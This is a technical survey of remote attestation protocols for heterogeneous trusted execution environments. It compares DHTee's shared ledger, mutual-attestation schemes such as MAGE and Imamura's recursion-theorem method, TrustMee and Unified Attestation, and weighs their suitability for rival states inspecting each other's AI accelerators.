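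The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is meant to let a protected virtual machine check a device's interface, lock its settings and then give it direct access to protected memory. Without it, data has to pass through a shared staging area in encrypted form, which is slow. Yin and Wang found that a B300 GPU in protected mode did arithmetic at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but a single program's transfers from processor to GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Language model throughput dropped by 13 to 27 per cent, although changes to the serving software recovered much of the loss. TDISP had not yet reached mainstream software when they wrote in mid-2026, so an owner asked to run its accelerators in protected mode could reasonably object to the slowdown.

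SPDM and TDISP would give a processor from one vendor a common way to request attestation evidence from another vendor's accelerator. But neither protocol determines which company's root certificate the accelerator's certificates chain to, or how much of the firmware the vendor measures.

### Two passing tokens compared

Tokens in a shared format can still label their verdicts differently. Suppose an inspecting party receives two tokens about NVIDIA GPUs of the same model, one from NVIDIA and one from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that runs its own attestation service. Both tokens follow the EAT standard. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the overall verdict in NVIDIA's token is called `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`. Alibaba Cloud calls its verdict `x-acs-overall-att-result`.

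A short dictionary could record that the two names correspond, but it could not show that the two services made the same checks, used the same reference values or rejected the same old firmware. The inspecting party would have to study both services to learn that, and then trust them to follow their rules. This ought to be the easy case, because the hardware in this example is identical.

Now suppose the tokens describe different devices and a future standard includes a claim called "protected memory". All three platforms below could plausibly report that claim as true.

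| Platform | What protects data in memory | Who supplies the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP | Encryption with a key that the hypervisor never holds | Whoever builds the software; on Google Cloud, Google supplies those for the firmware |
| NVIDIA GPU in protected mode | A barrier inside the chip that blocks outside access; the GPU's memory is not encrypted | NVIDIA |
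| Google TPU server | A hardened platform that allows no administrator access, which Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE" | Google |

All three answers may satisfy a customer who worries about a curious system administrator, but recording each one only as "true" would hide differences that matter to an inspecting party. An owner who can tamper with protected memory could change a program after the chip has measured it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU's memory, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. AMD's encryption covers a different part of the machine. Google relies partly on the physical security of its data centres, which keeps intruders out but would not restrain Google if it were the inspected owner.

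The standards let an attestation verifier read evidence from different vendors' chips, but the guarantees behind that evidence may still differ. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable for a given purpose and write that decision into the verifier's policy.

That is manageable when one company makes every decision. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a service on Google's cloud that combines NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots from independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. It also controls all the service's software, and its devices accept only what it has approved. Apple can therefore rank the three vendors' guarantees without their agreement.

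DHTee assumes that someone can list which attributes of different TEEs are equivalent. Two rival states have no arbiter to write that list, so they would have to negotiate it entry by entry, and each would have a reason to rate its own chips generously.

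## A shared ledger as translator: the DHTee design

Karanjai and colleagues designed DHTee for critical infrastructure such as power grids, where devices can have incompatible TEEs and different owners. In their typical case, a sensor with one kind of TEE has to send readings to servers with several other kinds. They did not design it for AI chips, and they leave GPU support to future work.

Several of the same researchers had described the problem in *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022). Vendors still ran attestation centrally, and researchers working on mixed hardware mostly hid the differences behind a common programming interface or a proxy service. DHTee replaces the central service with a ledger that the devices' owners run together. A companion paper, *DHTee* (Karanjai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), presents the same idea for cloud data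 and industrial devices.

### What the ledger holds

The ledger is a blockchain, a record of which several computers, called nodes, keep identical copies. The nodes add entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone with a copy can detect changes to old entries. DHTee uses a permissioned blockchain, meaning only authorised nodes can add blocks. Some of these nodes may be dishonest, but devices accept whatever the nodes jointly record.

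In the IETF's terms, the ledger is the attestation verifier, and a device that reads its results is the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues explain that this arrangement is convenient because a verifier can turn vendor-specific evidence into vendor-neutral results, and the relying party then needs to trust only one entity. In DHTee, that entity is a group of nodes with different owners.

Each node holds the public attestation key of every registered device. The nodes also share a table of hardware and software attributes, in which each numbered entry lists attributes from different TEEs that count as equivalent. The table can be stored outside the ledger, as long as all the nodes agree on its contents. Each device's TEE runs a small client program that sends requests to the ledger and reads results in DHTee's common format.

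To support a new TEE, the operators add its attributes and equivalences to the table and give the nodes the code to check its signatures.

### Enrolling a device

A device has to register its public key before it can take part, and there are two ways to do this.

The vendor can sign the device's public key and send the key and signature to the nodes. Each node already has the vendor's public key and uses it to check the signature. This works only for TEEs that allow third parties to run an attestation service, such as Intel's SGX with its data-centre attestation scheme, DCAP.

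Alternatively, a node can read the key from the device through a physical connection, so nobody has to vouch for it over a network. Karanjai and colleagues adapted this idea from *FPGA based Blockchain System for Industrial IoT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), in which a device's administrators jointly endorse its key. This method costs more and requires hardware with an interface for exporting the key.

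Physically enrolling AI chips could take considerable work. If each of four nodes had to read a key from each of 10,000 GPUs, staff would have to make 40,000 connections inside the owner's data centre. Karanjai and colleagues consider physical enrolment safe unless an adversary controls the connection, and an owner under inspection might well control it.

### From request to result

Suppose that device D₂ wants to check device D₁, which has a different TEE. The protocol has four steps.

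1. **Request.** D₂ posts a signed message to the ledger:

   request = (required attributes, identity of D₂, signature of D₂)

If D₂'s partner device is already known, D₂ includes that device's identity among the required attributes. Otherwise a scheduler chooses a device. The scheduler doesn't have to be trusted, because an unsuitable device will fail the check later.

2. **Evidence.** D₁ produces a report in its own format and sends the ledger

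   evidence = (report, k₁, identity of D₂, signature of D₁)

Here k₁ is D₁'s contribution to a key agreement, a procedure that gives two devices a shared secret key even if others can read their messages.

3. **Checking and conversion.** A node checks D₁'s signature against the registered key. It then uses the table of equivalences to compare the report with D₂'s requirements, writes the outcome in the common format and broadcasts it. The nodes run a consensus protocol to decide whether to add the outcome to the ledger.

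4. **Reading the result.** The ledger does not notify D₂, so D₂'s client has to look for the result. It also has to confirm with the nodes that they accepted the block, because a single dishonest node could send it a false one. If D₁ passed, the two devices set up an encrypted connection and no longer need the ledger. One way to do this is to run the attestation in the other direction, so that D₁ also checks D₂.

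Neither message, as published, contains a nonce. The ledger records the order in which messages arrive, but D₁ could have produced its evidence much earlier. An implementation could put a nonce inside D₁'s report, though the paper does not require one. Without a nonce, an inspected owner might be able to submit evidence that predates a software change.

### An Intel machine checks an AMD machine

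In Karanjai and colleagues' example, D₁ has AMD SEV, the family of TEEs that includes SEV-SNP, and D₂ has Intel SGX. SGX protects a single program in an area of memory called an enclave, whereas SEV protects a whole virtual machine.

The Intel machine creates an enclave and loads the DHTee client into it. The client writes the request, and the ledger forwards it to the AMD machine. If the AMD machine has no protected environment running the client, it starts one. The AMD machine then generates a report with its own hardware and returns the report and the key agreement information to the ledger.

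SEV has no dedicated command for checking a report, so a node does it. The node gets the processor's certificates from AMD's key server, checks the certificate chain, then extracts the processor's public key and uses it to check the report's signature. If both checks pass, the node converts the report into the common format. The client on the Intel machine reads the result from the ledger, so it never has to handle AMD certificates or interpret AMD reports.

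Using many attestation verifiers instead of one protects against a dishonest verifier, but the nodes must still trust the chip vendor, AMD. If AMD certified a key that did not belong to a real chip, every honest node would accept the key, and the ledger would record a false result.

The example also differs from the enrolment procedure, in which the nodes already hold every device's key. Fetching a certificate during the check helps because an SEV-SNP chip gets a new attestation key after a firmware update. A ledger that stored only the old key would reject the updated chip until someone enrolled it again.

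### What the design assumes

Karanjai and colleagues argue that DHTee adds no new vulnerabilities to the TEEs it connects. Their argument depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The ledger is permissioned and trustworthy as a whole | Every result, because a device accepts what the nodes recorded without examining the evidence itself |
| Attributes of different TEEs can be declared equivalent | The conversion, because otherwise a node could not tell whether an AMD report meets an Intel machine's requirements |
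| Vendors are honest | Enrolment through the vendor, because a dishonest vendor could register keys that belong to no real chip |
| The hardware is correct and has no backdoors | Enrolment by physical connection, and the truth of every report |
| Nobody exploits hardware flaws or side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing that can reveal secrets | The secrecy of attestation keys, without which someone else could sign a device's evidence |
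| All devices support the same basic cryptography | The encrypted connection between two devices after a successful check |
| Each device uses a single key pair | The simple registration scheme, with one public key for each device |

These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a power grid. The companies that share a grid may not fully trust one another, but they all want it to keep running, and they can usually agree to buy hardware from reputable vendors. Rivals in an AI agreement could not count on having a shared interest like this or on agreeing which vendors to trust.

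The security analysis does not cover attacks by an owner on its own hardware. The paper also explains how to enrol a device but not how to remove one whose key has leaked, so the nodes would need a separate procedure to stop accepting that key.

### The test on one server

Karanjai and colleagues measured DHTee's performance using Hyperledger Besu, open-source software for running Ethereum blockchains. They ran four nodes on one server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 128 gigabytes of memory, using a consensus protocol called Istanbul Byzantine Fault Tolerance (IBFT).

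The researchers compared plain blockchain transactions with transactions for which the nodes also carried out the checking and conversion step. They measured latency (the delay in processing a transaction) and throughput (the number of transactions processed per second) at different submission rates. They present the results in charts, with no numbers in the text, and conclude that the extra step did not change performance "significantly".

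The result suggests that checking evidence adds little work compared with running the ledger. This is plausible, since a check mostly involves verifying a few signatures and comparing some values. An inspection would also generate few transactions. Each check needs one for the request, one for the evidence and one for the result, so checking 10,000 servers once a day would take 30,000 transactions, or about one every three seconds. Even Bitcoin, which is slow for a blockchain, can process several per second.

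The experiment provides much less evidence about security or about how the system would work between distant organisations. All four nodes ran on the same machine, so their messages did not cross a long-distance network, and anyone who controlled the machine controlled all the nodes. The researchers report no trial in which a node failed or sent false information.

The DHTee paper also mentions no device with a TEE in the test. The server's processor, a Xeon E5-2620 v4, supports neither SGX nor SEV. The experiment therefore does not show that an Intel and an AMD machine can complete the exchange on real hardware, and it did not cover enrolment or GPUs. Three years later, Li and Lei tested a related ledger-based design, Pontis, on real SGX and Arm TrustZone hardware.

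A ledger with more validators, the nodes that vote on new blocks, would probably be slower. According to Besu's *Proof of authority consensus*, a network needs at least four validators to tolerate dishonest ones, and blocks take longer to add as the number of validators grows.

### Who runs the nodes

Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it can behave in any way at all, including lying or colluding with others. For their consensus protocol, Karanjai and colleagues cite Saltini and Hyland-Wood (2019), in *Correctness Analysis of Istanbul Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, who give the largest number of Byzantine nodes that a network of n nodes can tolerate:

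f(n) = ⌊(n − 1) / 3⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Four nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, and seven can tolerate two.

If the United States and China each ran two of the four nodes, either government could make both its nodes misbehave, which is one more than the ledger can tolerate. Besu can create a block only when at least two-thirds of the validators are working, so either government could halt the ledger by switching off its two nodes. If the two nodes sent false messages, the protocol would no longer guarantee that the honest nodes kept the same record. Running more nodes would not help as long as each government ran half of them.

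If every party runs the same number of nodes, the ledger needs at least four independent parties to tolerate one dishonest party, and seven to tolerate two that collude. Two rival states would therefore have to recruit at least two more parties that neither could pressure. If there were four parties and one of those recruits took orders from the US or Chinese government, that government would control half the nodes.

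The parties would also have to agree on how to change the membership. In Besu, existing validators vote to add or remove others. Besu's documentation recommends this type of consensus for participants who know each other and have "a level of trust between them". Rivals who expect each other to cheat don't have that trust, though companies that run a power grid together may.

If all the nodes use the same code to read evidence, one flaw in it could compromise them all, even if their operators are independent. Using different hardware can reduce some shared risks. For instance, *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) spreads a committee of nodes across different TEEs, on the assumption that an attacker needs a separate exploit for each type. But different hardware does not protect against a mistake in software that all the nodes share.

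The consensus protocol can also fail. Saltini and Hyland-Wood found that the original IBFT had two faults, even when the number of Byzantine nodes was within the tolerated limit. On networks that may lose or delay messages for an unknown period before becoming reliable, IBFT did not guarantee that honest nodes would keep the same record, or that every transaction would eventually enter it. In DHTee, two honest nodes might then hold different results for the same device, or a result might never appear. An inspecting party waiting for a result could not easily tell whether the ledger had stalled or the owner had withheld its evidence.

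*IBFT 2.0* (2019) later fixed these faults with a revised protocol and showed that it is robust on the same kind of network. Karanjai and colleagues write only "IBFT", but Besu's current documentation lists IBFT 2.0, so their test may have used the revised version.

A state with its own node would receive all the evidence and could check it itself. For that state, the ledger's main benefit would be a shared history that the other side could not secretly change, which could help if the two sides later disagreed about whether a cluster had passed a check months earlier. But the history would show only which evidence the nodes received and accepted, so false evidence that passed the checks would remain in it as a valid result.

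### Who decides what is equivalent

Even if every node were honest, the results would still depend on the accuracy of the table of equivalences. Karanjai and colleagues give one example of an equivalence, in which two attributes represent the same software on different hardware. They require the nodes to agree on the table's entries but do not say who should propose an entry or how to test it. The nodes could therefore agree on an entry whose two attributes do not provide the same protection.

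Showing that two measurements are equivalent can be difficult even when both cover the same program. An SGX measurement covers the program in the enclave, whereas an SEV-SNP measurement typically also covers a virtual machine's firmware and operating system kernel. The two values will differ, and the hashes alone don't show that they came from the same source code. Someone has to build both versions, examine what else each measurement covers, and decide whether the differences matter.

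This is harder when the software is secret. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier then has to trust whoever supplied the reference value, typically the program's developer. If inspectors were checking an AI company's own serving software, that developer would be the company under inspection.

Imamura proposes a way to reduce this trust. The developer builds the program inside one TEE and runs automated security checks on its source code inside another. Signed reports from the two TEEs link the running program to the results of the checks, without revealing the code. Imamura demonstrated the checking part by running a security analyser for Python code inside SGX. The approach still depends on secure hardware, and a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable results. The relying party must therefore specify the checks it requires, and two rivals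 would have to agree on these as well.

A related approach, property attestation, checks whether a device has some desired property rather than one exact configuration. In *PAL*M* (2026), the attestation verifier obtains reference values for the property from a "trusted authority". DHTee's table needs a similar authority, unless the nodes can fill that role by voting.

Equivalence between hardware attributes is more contentious. In *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (2026), an IETF draft for vendor-neutral attestation results, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues warn that different types of TEE "need not be treated as equivalent". According to the draft, a TEE that protects a single process, such as SGX, must be able to identify the software's developer, but this is optional for one that protects a virtual machine, such as SEV-SNP.

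This difference could matter in the example of the Intel and AMD machines. If the Intel machine required software from a particular developer, the AMD report might contain no matching attribute. The nodes would then have to reject the AMD machine or accept another attribute as close enough. Either choice is a judgement about security, though DHTee presents it as a translation.

Voit and colleagues also recommend that a relying party ask what type of TEE produced the evidence behind a result. In DHTee, D₂ trusts the ledger's result and has no information about which TEE scheme D₁ uses. This keeps the software on a small sensor simple, but an inspecting party would want to know whose hardware it was relying on, especially if it distrusted one of the vendors. The inspecting party could add the vendor to its list of required attributes, but it would then have to judge each vendor's TEE itself,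 which the ledger was meant to make unnecessary.

The table would also need constant maintenance. DHTee requires every attribute in a report to be registered, so the nodes would have to approve new entries whenever firmware or measured software changed. If rivals could veto entries, either could delay the other's security updates. Without a veto, the other parties could approve an entry that one rival considered unsafe.

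### What the nodes learn

Karanjai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider privacy in the current design. The ledger can reveal which devices have interacted. Some TEEs can prove they are genuine without identifying themselves, for example through Intel's EPID scheme, but DHTee cannot adopt this directly because other TEEs may not support it.

Because the nodes check the original reports, a node run by a rival would see details of each device's firmware and software as well as the history of interactions. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a device has weak firmware can target it more effectively, and they say attesters should send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust. But in DHTee, an owner has to send its evidence to a group that includes the other owners' nodes.

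The list of registered keys would also show how many devices an owner had enrolled, and request patterns could reveal which machines worked together. An agreement might entitle the inspecting party to some of this information, but the additional parties running nodes to guard against tampering with the ledger would receive it too.

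## Other ways to attest across different hardware

DHTee sends every check through a shared ledger, so the parties must agree on who runs its nodes, and those nodes see all the evidence. In some other published designs, the two devices check each other directly. Others keep an ordinary attestation verifier but let each device supply the code that reads its evidence, or use a service that translates between formats.

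### Two devices that check each other

*Towards Heterogeneous Remote Attestation Protocols* (Wagner and Beyerer, 2022) describes how an Intel SGX enclave and a computer with a TPM could attest to each other. As a computer starts, its TPM records hashes of the loaded software in protected registers, and it can later sign the registers' contents.

The exchange works as follows.

1. The TPM computer sends the enclave a nonce, N₁.
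2. The enclave creates its own nonce, N₂, and a pair of keys, one private (d₁) and one public (Q₁). It obtains a signed SGX report that contains its measurement and a hash of Q₁ and N₁, and sends the report with Q₁ and N₂.
3. The TPM computer checks the report's signature and measurement. Its TPM then creates a second key pair, d₂ and Q₂, and signs Q₂ together with N₂. It also signs the contents of its registers together with N₂.
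4. The enclave checks both signatures and compares the register contents with its reference values.
5. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same secret, Z = d₁Q₂ = d₂Q₁, and use it to encrypt later messages.

The private keys never leave the enclave and the TPM, so someone who intercepts the messages cannot calculate Z. The nonces stop either side from reusing old evidence, a protection missing from DHTee's published messages. Each side signs its public key as part of the attestation, which prevents an attacker in the middle from substituting another key.

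A successful exchange gives the two sides different assurances. The TPM computer verifies which program is in the enclave and that the hardware isolates that program from the operator of the enclave's machine. The enclave verifies which software the TPM computer loaded, from the operating system up to the applications, but a TPM does not isolate that software from the operator. An operator who can read the TPM computer's memory can therefore read whatever the enclave sends it.

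Wagner and Beyerer also wanted to include Arm's TrustZone, which divides a chip into a normal and a secure world. They knew of no standard attestation protocol for it, so they proposed running a software version of a TPM in the secure world and keeping the rest of the exchange unchanged. It was still unclear how to prove that all the software beneath this substitute TPM was intact. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) instead has a TrustZone device derive a secret key from a vendor key and the program's hash. The attestation verifier derives the same key to check the device. Anyone who can check a device this way can therefore also impersonate it, which is acceptable for a company checking its own devices but not for rivals checking each other's.

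Wagner and Beyerer had not yet built their protocol. They planned to base it on EKEP, which Google developed for communication between SGX enclaves. They expected the security analysis to be difficult, because each technology may protect against a different kind of attacker.

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Andrade, Silva and Correia (2026) present Hema (Heterogeneous Mutual Attestation), a protocol that lets two programs attest to each other whether their TEEs are the same type or different types, such as SGX and TrustZone. They argue that a dedicated protocol is more efficient and more secure than running a different vendor's procedure in each direction.

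Andrade and colleagues also formally verified Hema, meaning that they proved some of its properties mathematically. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in the order or contents of messages that testers might miss. However, it applies only to a model of the protocol and its attacker. Many such models let the attacker read, block and alter every message, but assume that the cryptography works and that devices keep their keys secret. A proof with those assumptions would cover someone tapping the line between two data centres, but not an owner who has extracted a key from its own chip. Before relying on Hema, an inspecting party would need to know which components the proof assumes are trustworthy.

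### Why two programs cannot contain each other's hash

Mutual attestation has a further problem, even on identical hardware. Each program needs a reference value for the other, but storing these values in the programs' own code creates a circular dependency. If a developer writes program B's hash into program A, A's hash changes. Writing A's new hash into B then changes B's hash, so the value stored in A is out of date.

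If a and b are the two measurements and H is the hash function, the developer needs

a = H(code of A, b) and b = H(code of B, a)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = H(code of A, H(code of B, a)), so two rounds of hashing that start from a must return a. With a 256-bit hash, each guess at a has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

This circularity arises when programs on both sides hold secrets. For instance, a developer's program might release model weights only to an evaluator's approved program, while the evaluator's program might release its test questions only to the developer's approved program. An ordinary inspection avoids the problem because only one side checks the other. Google's double-blind pilot avoided it by putting everything into one TEE that both parties checked from outside.

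*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) reviews several ways around the problem. The programs can fetch the reference values from a database once a set number of authorised signers have approved them, but rivals would have to agree on the signers. Alternatively, whoever launches the TEE can put the values in a field that the evidence includes but the measurement leaves out. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both have such a field. The program can read the values there but cannot tell what code they represent.

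A third option is to run the same program everywhere, so that each copy can use its own measurement as the reference value for the others. This does not work directly across different TEEs, because they measure the same program differently. *LATTE*, by Xu, Xiang and colleagues, addresses this by giving a program an identity that it keeps when it moves between TEEs. They built a prototype for SGX and for Penglai, a TEE for the open RISC-V processor design.

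Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, found a solution that requires no outside party. It relies on the fact that SGX, like SEV-SNP, calculates a measurement in steps as it loads a program. The developers first hash each program up to the point where information about the others would go, which gives an intermediate value sᵢ for program i. They collect all these values in a shared block

T = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

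and add the same block to the end of every program. When the hardware loads program i, it continues from sᵢ through the block and gets the final measurement

mᵢ = F(sᵢ, T)

where F stands for the remaining steps of the hash. T depends on the intermediate values but not on the final measurements, so there is no circularity. Program A can look up B's intermediate value in T, carry out the remaining steps itself, and get B's measurement.

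Chen and Zhang built a prototype by extending Intel's development kit for SGX. Each enclave needed an extra 62 kilobytes of memory to support up to 85 enclaves, and calculating one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds. They write that the method could work between different types of TEE if they calculate measurements similarly. SEV-SNP therefore looks compatible, but the prototype covers only SGX. Imamura points out that each new type of TEE would need changes to its development tools and to the program that loads the software.

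### Programs that can rebuild one another

Imamura's own solution gives each program the other's source code instead of its hash. If each program stored a full copy of the other, A would contain a copy of B, which would contain a copy of A. The solution avoids this circularity with a technique that resembles a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file.

Each program in Imamura's group contains the same block of data, which has a template for every member, and a short function that assembles any member's complete source code from the block. The block does not need to contain a copy of itself, because the function inserts its own copy of the block into the source code it assembles.

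The underlying mathematics is the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For a group of k programs, the task is to find source codes e₁ to eₖ such that, for every program i and input x,

run(eᵢ, x) = fᵢ(e₁, …, eₖ, x)

The left side is what program i produces from the input. The function fᵢ on the right is the behaviour its developer wants, which may use the source code of every program in the group. A version of the theorem for several programs guarantees that a solution exists and gives a way to construct it. Developers can therefore write each program as if the others' code were available, and a tool produces the finished versions.

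Each finished program can then calculate the other's reference value at runtime by assembling the other's source code, building it if necessary, and applying the TEE's measurement procedure. As with any independently obtained reference value, this works only if the build is exactly reproducible.

Imamura tested the method in two ways. In the first, two Python scripts used TPM evidence to check each other. The TPMs were software emulators, and the scripts accepted each other's attestation keys without verifying them. Each script also measured itself, so a dishonest one could have reported the wrong hash. The test shows that the calculated reference values match, but it gives no evidence of security against a real attacker.

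The second test used Nitro Enclaves, protected environments on Amazon's cloud. Each of two enclaves rebuilt the other's software image and calculated its measurements, which took just under seven seconds. Hashing the source code alone took less than a tenth of a second. These programs did almost nothing else, so realistic ones would take longer. The enclaves did not then exchange and check evidence.

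To avoid the delay, a separate TEE could build each program in advance and sign a statement linking the source code to the measurement. The other programs would then also have to trust that TEE's vendor.

Imamura calls the method architecture-independent because only the building and measuring steps change from one TEE to another. The argument is reasonable, but both tests paired devices of the same type. On mixed hardware, each program would still need code to check the other TEE's evidence and a copy of that TEE vendor's root key.

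Secrecy would be a greater obstacle for rivals. Every program in Imamura's group contains the source code of all the others, so an AI developer would have to give its code to the other side. MAGE shares only intermediate hashes, which lets secret programs take part, but the hashes don't reveal what either program does. Someone would have to examine the code separately and confirm that it produces the right hash. With either method, changing one program in a mutually dependent pair means redeploying both, so one owner could delay the other's security updates.

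### Evidence that brings its own checking code

TrustMee, a design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, keeps the attestation verifier but removes from it the code specific to each evidence format. The attester sends that code with its evidence, or tells the verifier where to find it. The code is in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers use to run untrusted programs in a sandbox, with no access to the rest of the machine. The code checks the evidence's signature and certificates and extracts the claims. The verifier then compares the claims with reference values and signs the result.

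The owner being inspected could send code that approves everything, so the verifier hashes the code and includes the hash in the result, along with the public key of anyone who signed the code. The verifier's policy can then accept only code with a particular hash or signer. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the code's output. Otherwise, malicious code could label its evidence as Intel's and have the verifier judge it by the rules for Intel chips.

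Someone still has to approve the code. An inspecting party that approves individual hashes would have to review every version, which is about as much work as reviewing a built-in checker, but a flaw in the code for one platform cannot affect the results for another. Accepting anything the chip's vendor has signed would save work, but a vendor under the inspected owner's control could sign code that accepts false evidence. The added risk is limited, because the same vendor could already certify a false attestation key. An honest vendor can also make mistakes, and TrustMee cannot detect approved code that misreads its own platform's evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues let the verifier's operator decide which signers to trust.

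By default, the verifier runs even unknown code, but it limits the code's computation and blocks network access. The policy can reject the result afterwards. The verifier's safety therefore depends on the sandbox. The sandbox's compiler has had two known flaws on ordinary x86 processors that could have let code escape, and an owner that wanted to corrupt an inspection would have good reason to look for more.

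Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee with evidence from AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and compared it with Trustee's built-in code.

| Evidence | Time compared with Trustee's own code | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | 3.67 times as long | Cryptography runs slowly inside the sandbox |
| SEV-SNP, with cryptography outside the sandbox | 1.47 times as long, or under 3 milliseconds more | The remaining cost of the sandbox |
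| TDX | 3.3 per cent faster | A faster library for Intel evidence, which outweighs the cost of the sandbox |
| SGX | 6.7 per cent faster | The same library |

These figures are for code the verifier has already compiled. Compiling new code took about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX, but the verifier can store the result. An extra 3 milliseconds for each of 10,000 servers would add only 30 seconds to an inspection, so speed is no reason to reject the design.

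They also wrote checkers for two kinds of software evidence. One checker reads the policy that determines which packaged programs a protected virtual machine may run. Trustee reports only a hash of this policy, so TrustMee gives the relying party much more information about what the machine's owner has allowed.

### Services that translate between formats

Unified Attestation, a framework developed by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, covers both American and Chinese hardware. Its software is public under the name Jinzhao Attest. The documentation, Asterinas' *Jinzhao Attest* (2023), lists these TEEs:

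- Intel's SGX and TDX;
- CSV, a TEE for virtual machines from the Chinese processor maker Hygon;
- TrustZone on Kunpeng, Huawei's line of server processors;
- HyperEnclave, a TEE from Ant Group.

The software can check reports from all of them and generate reports for all except Kunpeng. The list contains no AMD processors and no accelerators.

The state-owned bank ICBC and Ant Group led work on the framework as part of a programme of the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance, according to DataFunSummit's *Unified Remote Attestation for TEE Interoperability*. The programme aimed to let financial companies process confidential data together even when they had bought different systems. AntTech's *Research Report on Interoperability of Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environments* reports that the project connected five TEE platforms. The alliance has also published a technical specification that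 uses the framework for its section on TEEs, according to BestHub's *Beijing FinTech Alliance Releases Privacy Computing Interoperability Platform Technical Specification*.

Unified Attestation puts each platform's evidence into a common report format and checks it against a common policy, which can refer to any attribute from any supported TEE. A relying party can therefore set separate requirements for Intel and Hygon chips, which DHTee's table of equivalences doesn't allow, but it has to understand both well enough to do so. Aublin (2026) lists awareness of each TEE's characteristics as one requirement for a unifying framework, which could then refuse to run a program on a TEE that would make the program less secure.

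A central service or a software library on the relying party's own machine can do the checking. DataFunSummit describes the service as a "neutral proxy" that hides the differences between platforms, but a rival country may not see its operator as neutral. The United States would have little reason to accept verdicts from Ant Group or a Chinese state bank, just as China has little reason to accept NVIDIA's. The library would suit rivals better because its source code is public, so an inspecting party could review it and run its own copy, though it would still depend on the chipmakers' keys.

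Pontis, by Li and Lei, combines a blockchain with a distributed service called the Coordinator, which converts vendors' different attestation procedures into a common form outside the blockchain. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, register the devices and record their attestation status. Unlike DHTee, Pontis keeps vendor-specific code off the blockchain, but a relying party must also trust the Coordinator. JANUS, the blockchain design in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* (2024), also changes the root of trust inside the device.

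Pontis mainly saves work when many devices need to trust one another. *Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every TEE attests every other directly, communication grows with the square of the number of TEEs. A group of 100 devices would need 100 × 99 = 9,900 one-way attestations. If each device attests once and the others read the result, the group needs only 100, about 99 per cent fewer, which matches the largest saving that Li and Lei report. An inspecting party already checks each server only once, so it would gain almost nothing from Pontis.

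In Li and Lei's tests on SGX and TrustZone, an attestation took 60 milliseconds with more than 10,000 TEE instances, and setting up an encrypted channel between the two types of TEE took 5 milliseconds. One processor can run many instances, so they did not necessarily test 10,000 separate chips.

### Hardware tested and accelerator support

All the tests described here used processors, security chips or software emulators, not AI accelerators. TrustMee would probably be the easiest design to extend to accelerators, because someone could write a checker for an accelerator's evidence without changing the attestation verifier. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues mention NVIDIA's GPU evidence as another format that verifiers have to handle, but did not build a checker for it. They suggest that separate checkers could work together on evidence from several devices, which would suit a server with an AMD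 processor and NVIDIA GPUs.

MAGE and Imamura's method are harder to apply to a GPU itself. Both require developers to add data to the measured software, and a GPU's owner cannot add data to firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A program on the server's processor could still use either method and check the GPU separately.

In the table, a trusted third party means anyone other than the two sides and the makers of their hardware.

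| Design | Trusted third party | Hardware tested | Accelerator support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Beyerer's protocol | None | None; designed for SGX, TPMs and TrustZone | None |
| Hema | Not specified in the abstract | Not specified in the abstract, which gives SGX and TrustZone as examples of TEEs | None mentioned in the abstract |
| MAGE | None | SGX | None |
| Imamura's method | None, unless a separate TEE builds the programs | Software TPM emulators; Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | None |
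| TrustMee | The verifier's operator, unless the relying party runs its own; the signer of the checking code, unless the relying party reviews it | Evidence from SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX | Possible with a new checker, but none built |
| Unified Attestation | The service's operator; none with the local library | SGX, HyperEnclave, Kunpeng TrustZone and Hygon CSV; the documentation also lists TDX | None listed |
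| Pontis | The Coordinator and whoever runs the ledger | SGX and TrustZone | None reported |

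## Whether the parties need a common root of trust

The designs for mixed hardware let one party read evidence from another party's chips, but every check ultimately relies on a key that somebody has to trust. Rivals have to agree on whose key that is, whichever protocol they use.

### Four ways to arrange trust

| Arrangement | What the parties accept | Who could make false evidence pass | Published example |
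|---|---|---|---|
| Shared root | One authority certifies the keys of every chip | That authority | NVIDIA's attestation service, for its own GPUs |
| Mutual recognition | Each side's attestation verifier holds the other side's roots as well as its own | The vendor of the inspected chip | DHTee and TrustMee |
| Split authority | A report passes only if several authorities support it | Those authorities acting together | Apple's service on Google's cloud, which needs two independent roots for sensitive components |
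| No trusted chip | Neither side relies on any chip's certificate | Nobody through certificates alone; a cheat would have to get past physical checks | The traffic-hashing device of Cankaya and colleagues |

Customers who buy all their accelerators from one vendor already use a shared root of trust. Extending this to several vendors would require a single authority to certify keys in, for example, both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, and that authority could then forge evidence for either.

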